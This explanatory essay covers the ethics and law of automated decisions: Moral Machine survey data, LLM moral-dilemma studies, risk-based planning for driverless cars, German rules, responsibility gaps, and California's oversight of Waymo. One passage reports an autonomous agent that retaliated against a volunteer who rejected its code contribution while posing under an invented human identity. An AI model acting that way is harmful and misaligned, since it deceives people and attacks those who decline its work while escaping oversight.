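The same researchers, with others, then surveyed the public online. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, opened in June 2016, that showed visitors a car about to crash and two possible outcomes. In one example, the car either stays on course and kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerves and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, in sessions of 13 choices.

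The site varied nine factors: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The factors varied largely at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so users choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four.

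The other two strong preferences were for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Users cared little whether the car swerved or whether the victims were inside it. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over the homeless.

The researchers grouped 130 countries by the pattern of their answers and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" consists of Latin America, France and some places once under French rule. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern, where users also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Users in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status, and those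 in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. These are correlations, and Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes.

These national figures are easy to misread because the project's website rescales them, giving 0 to the country with the weakest preference and 1 to the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which uses these scores to test robots run by language models, lists Japan at 0.00 for sparing more people and the United States at 0.68. Japan's zero means only that the preference was weaker there than in the other ranked countries. A manufacturer who read it as no preference would build a robot for Japan that ignored how many people it could spare.

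The visitors were also self-selected. Awad and colleagues concede that their sample may not match any country's population and probably leans towards people who like technology. They point out that the clusters resemble cultural groupings already known from other surveys. This makes it unlikely that the answers are noise, but millions more responses would not correct for the absence of people who never visited the site.

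Even with a perfect sample, someone would have to decide how to combine the answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the Moral Machine data to give each of 137 countries a set of 24 weights and treats each country as a voter. If the votes count equally, a small country has as much influence as India. Pooling every click instead would favour the countries with the most visitors, and 448,125 visitors came from one country.

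### The same dilemmas for language models

Researchers have since put these dilemmas to language models, because such models have begun to control robots and other machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models come closer to human preferences, and that the gap follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in size cuts it by roughly the same proportion. This is evidence that models can learn what people tend to say, but it does not show that machines should act on it. A model that matched the Moral Machine results perfectly would also favour executives over homeless people.

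*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts the older passenger dilemmas, and in some versions tells the model that it is in the car, sometimes with a family member. But a model can't die in the crash and doesn't buy cars, so its answers provide little evidence about the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) has models answer in the role of different kinds of people. If the role changes the answer, a developer who wants to use the model still has to decide whom it should imitate.

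### What the dilemmas leave out

Many engineers and philosophers think the trolley problem is the wrong place to start, partly because crashes that pose such a dilemma must be very rare. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare they are, since drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and those who survive may not have noticed one. They argue that people should agree beforehand on what the car ought to do, however seldom the dilemma arises.

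That is true, but the rarity of genuine dilemmas also makes a special rule for them dangerous. Suppose a fleet meets one genuine dilemma in every 100 million kilometres, and its software wrongly reports one in every 10 million. In ten of every eleven cases where the cars sacrificed someone, there would have been no dilemma. Unless detection is extremely reliable, braking hard in lane may be the better policy, even for someone who would pull the lever in the original trolley problem.

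The dilemmas also assume that the car knows who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. A real planner has to compare, say, a 30 per cent chance of killing a motorcyclist with a 10 per cent chance of killing the passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues raised almost the same question in 2015, but their surveys did not test it. Participants also could not choose a third option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the usual two options with a set of four that adds a compromise and a reframed alternative. Its 31 participants are too few to measure public opinion, but the design is closer to driving, where slowing down early is usually possible.

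The most serious complaint is that a preference can be popular without being justified. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warned against drawing early conclusions from such public surveys. Awad and colleagues agree that public opinion should not be the final judge. They say that a government which gives children no special status should know it will have to explain this when a car kills children. The survey is useful for forecasting public anger. But they also suggest that the three strongest preferences may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics". To support that suggestion, they would need an argument that the preferences are right.

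### Risk in ordinary driving

The main alternative starts from routine manoeuvres. When a car overtakes a cyclist while another car approaches, moving out by half a metre makes the cyclist safer and a head-on crash slightly more likely. Almost all such manoeuvres hurt nobody, but over millions of them the gap left for the cyclist affects how many cyclists and how many drivers die. In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission took this approach and treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

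Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the idea into working software. For each candidate path, their planner estimates a risk for every road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

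Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car doing 15 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with his bicycle and is doing 5 m/s, his speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by less than 0.6. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the change into a probability of serious injury, which serves as the harm score. The model distinguishes people protected by a vehicle from those who are not, but it deliberately ignores age, sex and health. This treats people equally in one sense but not in another, because the same impact is more likely to kill a frail pedestrian of eighty, and the planner will underestimate her risk.

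The planner first discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other is left. If the risk of overtaking is too high, the car stays behind the cyclist. It then adds costs for discomfort and lost time to a cost for risk:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

Each w is a weight. J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, so it favours the lowest total risk. J_E is the average difference in risk between any two people, so it favours equality. J_M depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The designers take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls. J_R is a discount for people responsible for the danger.

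An invented example shows how the first three terms can disagree. The risks are in millionths:

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 8 | 2 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 4 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Average difference (J_E) | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Worst possible harm, from 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The average term slightly favours the close pass, and the equality term strongly favours the wide one. The worst-harm term favours the close pass, because a head-on crash would be worse than clipping the cyclist. Since that term ignores how unlikely the crash is, the designers shrink it by raising the harm to a power, γ. The car picks the pass with the lower total score. If all the weights are 1 and γ is 25, the wide pass scores 7.5 and the close pass 8.3, so the car gives the cyclist room. If γ is 20 instead,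 the wide pass scores 41.2 and the car passes close to the cyclist. The value of γ therefore determines who bears the risk here, although hardly anyone affected could have an opinion about it.

The discount for responsibility applies, for example, to a pedestrian who steps out illegally because he knows the car will stop. The planner would give his risk less weight, but never zero. As printed, the formula for J_R adds up the discounts, whereas J_B averages the risks. Unless the software averages both, a large discount could make a plan that endangers him score better than one that doesn't. Motor vehicles also carry some responsibility because of their weight, whatever their drivers do. But the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge. And a planner that ignores age might give a child who runs out from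 behind a parked car, as in Santa Monica, the same discount as an adult.

They tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, those to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while those to the car's own passengers were about the same. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in cars.

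In the accidents that occurred in the simulation, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the test also left out responsibility. The simulation shows that developers can build such a planner and that it can shift risk away from the people most exposed. How far it should do so depends on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to a future "social consensus".

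Geisslinger and colleagues plan to look for that consensus by studying users' preferences, which again means relying on surveys. Experts would choose the form of the equation and the public would choose its numbers, although people find it harder to choose between two exponents than to decide whether a car should spare a boy or an old man. They also want to leave room for individual choice, but that would recreate the problem Bonnefon and colleagues found, because passengers could pick the settings that best protected themselves.

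### What Germany decided

A legislature can settle some of these questions for everyone, as Germany has tried to do. In 2016 its transport minister appointed fourteen people to an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included a Catholic bishop, professors of law and philosophy, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the country's largest motoring club, but none represented an organisation of cyclists or pedestrians.

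The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued twenty rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, in line with the preferences of the Moral Machine's users. Rule 8 states that programmers cannot resolve a genuine dilemma between one life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Rule 9 conflicts with the users' preference for sparing the young, because it prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in an unavoidable accident.

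The commission also refused to require passengers to sacrifice themselves, because it thought that nobody has a duty to die for strangers. Yet under Rule 9, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. In one of the commission's own examples, a car on a hillside road can either hit some children or go over a cliff. The rules leave open what the car should do, because the passenger has no duty to die but may not sacrifice the children either.

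Parliament put part of this into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (*keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale*). The government's reasons for the bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Drucksache 19/27439*) give age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of such characteristics.

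The act also deals with a more common problem, in which the lane is blocked and the car would have to cross a solid white line to get past. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may approve it. This returns the judgement to a person, but only when there is time to consult one.

### Does the ban still allow counting heads?

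Suppose the brakes fail and the car must hit either one pedestrian or five. A system that hits the one has not used anyone's personal characteristics, since changing the age or sex of any of the six would not change the count. The statute's wording therefore does not forbid this choice, and the duty to reduce harm seems to favour it. The government's explanation does not mention numbers in its passage on dilemmas, but it says that any rule for them must respect human dignity and the right to life. That is a serious limit in Germany, where the Constitutional Court in 2006 struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

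The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving did address the number of victims, in two sentences of Rule 9 that the statute leaves out. The first prohibits setting off victims against one another. The second reads: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." The commission reconciled them by considering when the choice is made. Before anyone knows who will be hit, a policy that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, including the eventual victim's, much as with vaccination. But it is wrong to pick out one person in an emergency and kill him to save others.

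On that reasoning, the car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander who was safe until then, even to save five people in the road. If all six are already in the car's path, the commission thought it reasonable to ask for the fewest deaths, but its members could not agree and called for more study. Awad and colleagues read Rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice the few for the many, but the rule leaves this open only when all of them are already in the car's path.

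The comparison with vaccination works only if the policy lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure", as the commission itself required. A policy of saving the greater number probably fails this test. A commuter who cycles alone will more often be the one person hit than one of the five spared, while children who walk to school in a group will mostly benefit. The commuter could be worse off than if the car simply braked in its lane, and he could foresee this before any accident.

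A planner like Geisslinger's raises the same difficulty even when there is no dilemma. Suppose one path exposes five people to a risk of 2 millionths each, and another exposes one person to a risk of 8 millionths. The averaging term favours the second path, because its total risk is 8 millionths rather than 10. The number of people has affected the choice, although the planner has no information about who they are and the car will probably hit none of them. A manufacturer could raise the weight on equality to protect the single person, or lower it, and the ban on using personal characteristics would allow either.

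## Can a decision be left with nobody responsible for it?

A driverless car may knock down a cyclist although its makers tested it thoroughly and nobody chose the distance it left him. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make such cases more and more common. His argument, with a step about machines that others supplied, runs like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
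2. The makers and users of a learning machine may lack that control and foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore a learning machine can cause a harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Matthias defends only the claims about people. Robert Sparrow added the claim about machines in 2007, when he argued that nobody can punish an autonomous weapon because it cannot suffer.

### How much must a maker foresee?

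Matthias's clearest example is a set of sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower, run by software that has to keep adapting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should wait there, but not afterwards. The software learns this by trial and error, so it has to make errors. It might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at great cost to his firm. In older software a programmer wrote every step, so every mistake was a programmer's mistake. Here the manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will approach the shortest possible, but it cannot predict what the lifts will do at a particular moment.

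Matthias thinks blame requires something close to that prediction. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run near their best is no use, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no mistake. This standard is too strict. A drug company may know that its pill will damage the liver of one patient in 10,000 without knowing which patient. If it hides the figure, it is to blame for the damage. Similarly, a drunk driver who cannot control his car at the moment of the crash is still to blame, because he could have controlled his drinking. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is probably the one that matters to most victims.

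Ignorance also stops working as an excuse once people know the harm can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released a self-copying program on the internet as an experiment and did not expect it to spread so fast. People could debate at the time whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse now. Waymo may not have foreseen that its August 2025 software would make cars drive past stopped school buses, but it could not say that about incidents after the first reports.

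Driverless cars also differ from Matthias's lifts in how their software changes. Waymo's developers test a version before releasing it to the whole fleet, whereas the lifts keep changing after the manufacturer has installed them. A tested version can still behave in ways its developers didn't expect, but they can withdraw it.

The greater difficulty is that showing nobody is to blame does not yet show a gap in responsibility. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with a twenty-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Matthias accepts this as an ordinary accident. He then imagines a rover that has learned to judge terrain from pictures and drives itself into a hole. Again nobody is to blame, but this case presumably differs from an ordinary accident because a decision led to the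 loss, and if a person had made that decision, we would expect him to answer for it. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that somebody *ought* to answer, and many critics reject it.

### The sceptics

Some critics say that choosing to use the machine is enough to make someone responsible. Whoever puts a self-driving car on the road knows that it will sometimes go wrong, and so answers for the risk even if he could not foresee the crash. He deserves blame if the risk was unreasonable, but if it was reasonable, nobody should be blamed.

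Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine doesn't control its own behaviour well enough for its risks to be morally acceptable. A self-driving car that fails to recognise one pedestrian in fifty in heavy rain has a control gap even if it has not yet hit anyone. Looking for control gaps has a practical advantage over looking for a culprit, because engineers can measure the failure rate before the car leaves the factory.

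Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who worry about gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. He thinks neither their supposed consequences nor the moral rules of warfare give much reason for alarm. In a related argument, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. They argue that it can accept the same from machines if the makers reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as is technically feasible.

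Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a learning system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think responsibility gaps do harm. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

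The reply works best for the newest systems. Once a type of machine has a record of failures and an agreed way of testing for them, its makers can be negligent in the same way a bridge-builder can. Even then, the sceptics have dealt only with blame, and a victim who accepts that nobody was at fault may still want to know why the harm happened.

### Four gaps in one housing office

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. An invented case illustrates all four. A city buys a trained model that ranks homeless families for emergency flats. A mother who has fled a violent husband gets a low rank, sleeps in her car with her children, and falls seriously ill. It later turns out that the model had learned to treat frequent changes of address as a sign that a family would soon move on.

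The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias described. If the developers tested the model with reasonable care and the city had no warning of the fault, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the mother's illness.

She also asks her caseworker why other families came first. The caseworker knows only the rank, so she cannot explain the decision to the mother or understand her own part in it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a *moral accountability gap*. It concerns the ordinary expectation that people can give reasons for what they do, whether or not anyone means to punish them.

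The *public accountability gap* arises when a public body has the power to ask questions and impose consequences, but nobody who appears before it can explain the decision. For example, councillors might summon the head of housing, who refers them to the supplier. The supplier then says that the model is a trade secret and that the address data came from another agency.

The *active responsibility gap* arose before the model ranked anyone. The engineers thought their duty was to predict the length of stays accurately, and the housing staff thought the supplier was checking for harm. Nobody thought it was their job to ask how the model would treat people who were fleeing. If an engineer had known he ought to ask but lacked the training or nerve, that would also have been an active responsibility gap.

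Closing one gap can leave the others open. Publishing the model would help the councillors, but might not make anyone culpable. A gap can also arise when the software does not learn, as with the Therac-25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this radiation machine massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included programming errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of earlier accidents, and investigators found it hard to place the blame on one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Many people were also involved in Robodebt, but it is a poor example of a culpability gap because lawyers had warned officials that the plan needed new legislation.

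Nyholm, Lang and a co-author, writing about medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect, propose that people fill such gaps by volunteering to take responsibility. A hospital could take on some responsibility for a wrong diagnosis even if it was not strictly to blame. In the housing case, the city could apologise, find the family a flat and change the system. That would give the mother someone to turn to, but it would not make an innocent official guilty, and it would depend on the city's goodwill unless a law required it.

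Sometimes nobody can find the person responsible. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent attacked a volunteer on a software project after he rejected its contribution. It had a name and an invented human identity, but nobody could identify its operator. Nguyen and colleagues claim that accountability in some arrangements is unachievable "regardless of effort", though they mean as long as the arrangement stays the same. Requiring operators to register would change it. A person presumably set this agent running, so the case is a clearer example of an oversight gap, in which nobody can check who did what, than of a harm with no culprit.

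### When a panel decides

A group can make a decision that nobody is responsible for, even if all its members are human and easy to find. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom decide by majority vote whether a ride-hailing platform should close a driver's account. All three vote to close it, and the driver turns out to be innocent. Each can truthfully say that the account would have been closed without his or her vote.

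Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study such cases mathematically. They start from the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. (They take the wording from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated the principle in order to attack it.) They interpret it strictly: a member is responsible for a bad outcome only if he had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This gives the following results for a wrongful closure:

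| Ruth | Sam | Tom | Responsible if all vote at once | Responsible if they vote in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Close | Nobody | Nobody |
| Close | Close | Keep | Nobody | Nobody |
| Close | Keep | Close | Nobody | Tom |
| Keep | Close | Close | Nobody | Sam and Tom |

When they vote at once, no single vote guarantees the outcome. When they vote in turn and know the earlier votes, Tom decides if Ruth and Sam have split, so he is responsible. If Ruth voted to keep the account and Sam voted to close it, Sam is responsible too, because he could have saved it by voting with her. But if Ruth and Sam have both voted to close, Tom can no longer save the account. Sam could not have guaranteed its survival either, because a vote to keep it would only have left the choice to Tom.

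The strict test excuses people whom most of us would blame. A milder test would hold a panel member responsible if they could have changed the result by voting differently, given how the others actually voted. Under this test, both members of the majority in a two-to-one vote are responsible, but all three members of a unanimous panel are still excused.

Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) asks who could have prevented the gap. If Sam had voted to keep the account, either it would have stayed open or Tom would have been responsible for closing it. If Ruth had voted to keep it, either it would have stayed open or Sam and Tom would both have been responsible. So when Ruth and Sam both vote to close, each has what Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If a fraud program cast Ruth's vote, and a program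 cannot bear responsibility, only Sam would have it. They prove that if *n* members each act once in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at level *n* or lower. Responsibility for the gap is a weaker charge than causing the harm, but it suits people who run procedures. In one of their examples, a conference chair assigns no reviewer to a paper, so no reviewer can be at fault for failing to read it, and the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is at fault.

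A panel can also change its voting rule. If closing an account took a unanimous vote, each member would have a veto, and all three would be responsible for closing an innocent driver's account. But it would become harder to hold anyone responsible for the opposite mistake. If a dangerous driver kept his account because all three voted for him, they could blame each other, since no member alone could have guaranteed his removal. Clemency for condemned prisoners has this structure in many American states, where the board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If both refuse to spare an innocent prisoner, neither could have saved him alone.

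Removing gaps for both kinds of mistake can require concentrating power. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao studied procedures in which members act in several steps and know everything that has happened so far. They proved that the only such procedures without gaps are "elected dictatorships", which always reach a step where one member alone can secure either outcome. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees considered panels that judge options by several criteria. Such a panel's procedure has to be a plain dictatorship if it leaves no gap and doesn't split responsibility for different aspects of the result. Jiang and Naumov warn that these results hold only for the kinds of procedure studied, and that many others avoid gaps without a dictator. Still, a platform that wants one person to answer for every closure will often have to let one person decide.

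### Blaming the nearest human, or the machine

In practice, the wrong person may be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. Commentators often apply the term to the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona.

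The caseworker in the housing office would be a clear example if the city disciplined her for sending the letter. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals is a harder case, because the assistant did make a mistake. But Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past the bus. It would be fair to give the assistant some of the blame, but unfair to end the inquiry without examining that design.

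Companies and officials can also blame the machine. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls it *moral outsourcing* when people hold technology responsible for a harm and so excuse those who built it or chose to use it. Someone who complains that robots are taking jobs, for example, leaves out the employers who bought the robots.

Air Canada's defence in a 2024 case came close to leaving nobody responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument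 "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages. The tribunal required no more foresight than the airline needed to test the chatbot on its own refund policy, which it could have done even if nobody there could have predicted that particular answer.

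A lawsuit against Workday, an American company whose software helps employers sort job applications, suggests the opposite. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He says that companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours, and that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In an earlier ruling, summarised by the law firm Akin Gump, the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it.

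On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed. She let applicants from outside California rely on that state's civil-rights law because they allege that Workday designed and ran its screening tools there. HR Dive reports that she also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the tools had screened her out because of patterns linked to medical leave and recovery. Press reports differ on what she dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026) mentions the plaintiffs' racial discrimination claim, while Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) says she dismissed only a claim about Asian American applicants. The narrower account is probably right, because the plaintiffs still sought to represent applicants in a race discrimination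 claim that autumn.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of possibly millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. In a brief quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. Lin plans to hear arguments about the larger group in March 2027.

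In the opinion piece *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) argues that Air Canada and Workday both treated the decision as outside their control. She adds that a recruiter who sees only a recommendation may be able to do little except approve it, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. She argues that software cannot bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with those who designed, bought and configured the software.

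The comparison is not quite fair to Workday. Air Canada's argument would have left Moffatt with only a chatbot to sue, while Workday points to employers, which have money and are subject to the same discrimination laws. Workday's factual claims may also be true, including that most customers never used the tool that compares an applicant's skills with the job. But if Lin accepts its argument against group claims, each applicant will have to find out which tools an employer had switched on and how they affected the application, something they can rarely do from a rejection email.

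The plaintiffs rely on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it puts one group at a disadvantage, so they do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If they win, a court could hold Workday liable without finding that any engineer or recruiter deserves blame.

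## Whom does the law hold to account for a driverless car?

Early on Saturday 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They signalled it to stop and found that it was a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. KTNV reports that the car pulled over and connected them to a company employee. The police did not write a ticket. Sweeney's *No driver, no hands, no clue* quotes the department's statement that "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

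California police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, even when they knew whose car it was. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that the citation went on a driver's licence, so only a licensed person could receive one. A parking ticket goes to the car's registered owner, so an officer can leave one on an empty Waymo. According to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, the company received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 each.

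### California's notice of noncompliance

California's answer was Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law that police have been able to use since 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue the manufacturer a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. The term "manufacturer" includes companies like Waymo that fit their driving systems to other firms' cars. The notice records the alleged offence, the time and place, the number plate, and the fact that the software was driving.

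After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company has to send it to the DMV. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows 72 hours from receipt, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit. According to the statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute the notice.

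The department can then ask for an explanation. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets it demand camera footage, the car's steering and braking commands, and the software version that was running. An employee speaking through the car's loudspeaker could hardly have given the San Bruno officers any of this. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the fault.

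The notice carries no fine or licence points, which is why the law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls it "an indirect mechanism" in Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at Berkeley, compares it to the way regulators deal with a power station that breaches its pollution permit. The regulators and the company discuss the problem while the company risks losing its permit.

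California has a fixed rule for human drivers, who normally lose their licence if they get four points within twelve months. The department has no such number for fleets, so it has to apply a standard and judge when a pattern of driving has become too dangerous. A fixed number would be hard to set fairly, because a fleet that drives fifty times as far as its rival will probably receive more notices even if each of its cars drives better.

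Waymo's parking tickets suggest that small fines do little, so the lack of a fine may not help the industry much. The company received about 11 tickets a day in San Francisco in 2025 and about 21 a day in the first half of 2026. Its fleet was growing, which may explain much of the increase, but a taxi company can also treat $115 as a cost of picking up passengers, which it cannot do with the loss of its permit. The weakness of the notice is that there seems to be no public count of how many notices police have issued since July, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officers use them or what the department does with them.

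### Ordering a fleet off the freeway

The DMV used its power over permits in November 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Within days, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred the company from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

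The department found that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to a statement quoted in ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department normally has to give 30 days' notice before it suspends a permit, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company may then ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The department's director, or a staff member the director appoints, hears the case.

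CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the DMV will lift its freeway ban. The DMV was unlikely to accept a promise, since Waymo had already changed its software after similar incidents in the spring. The ban was still in force when Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported on it, using crash figures up to 19 November. Waymo continued to run on ordinary streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that it also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

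In a statement to KTVU, reported in *Waymo to stop driving on California freeways following DMV order*, Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. That is a fair point about harm, but a regulator who waited for a car to hit a road worker would be acting too late. The order also barred cars from freeways even if they had never driven into a construction zone. Banning human drivers for other people's mistakes would be unjust, but a fleet-wide ban makes sense for cars that share software. If Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban would also lead to injuries, but nobody has yet shown that they are.

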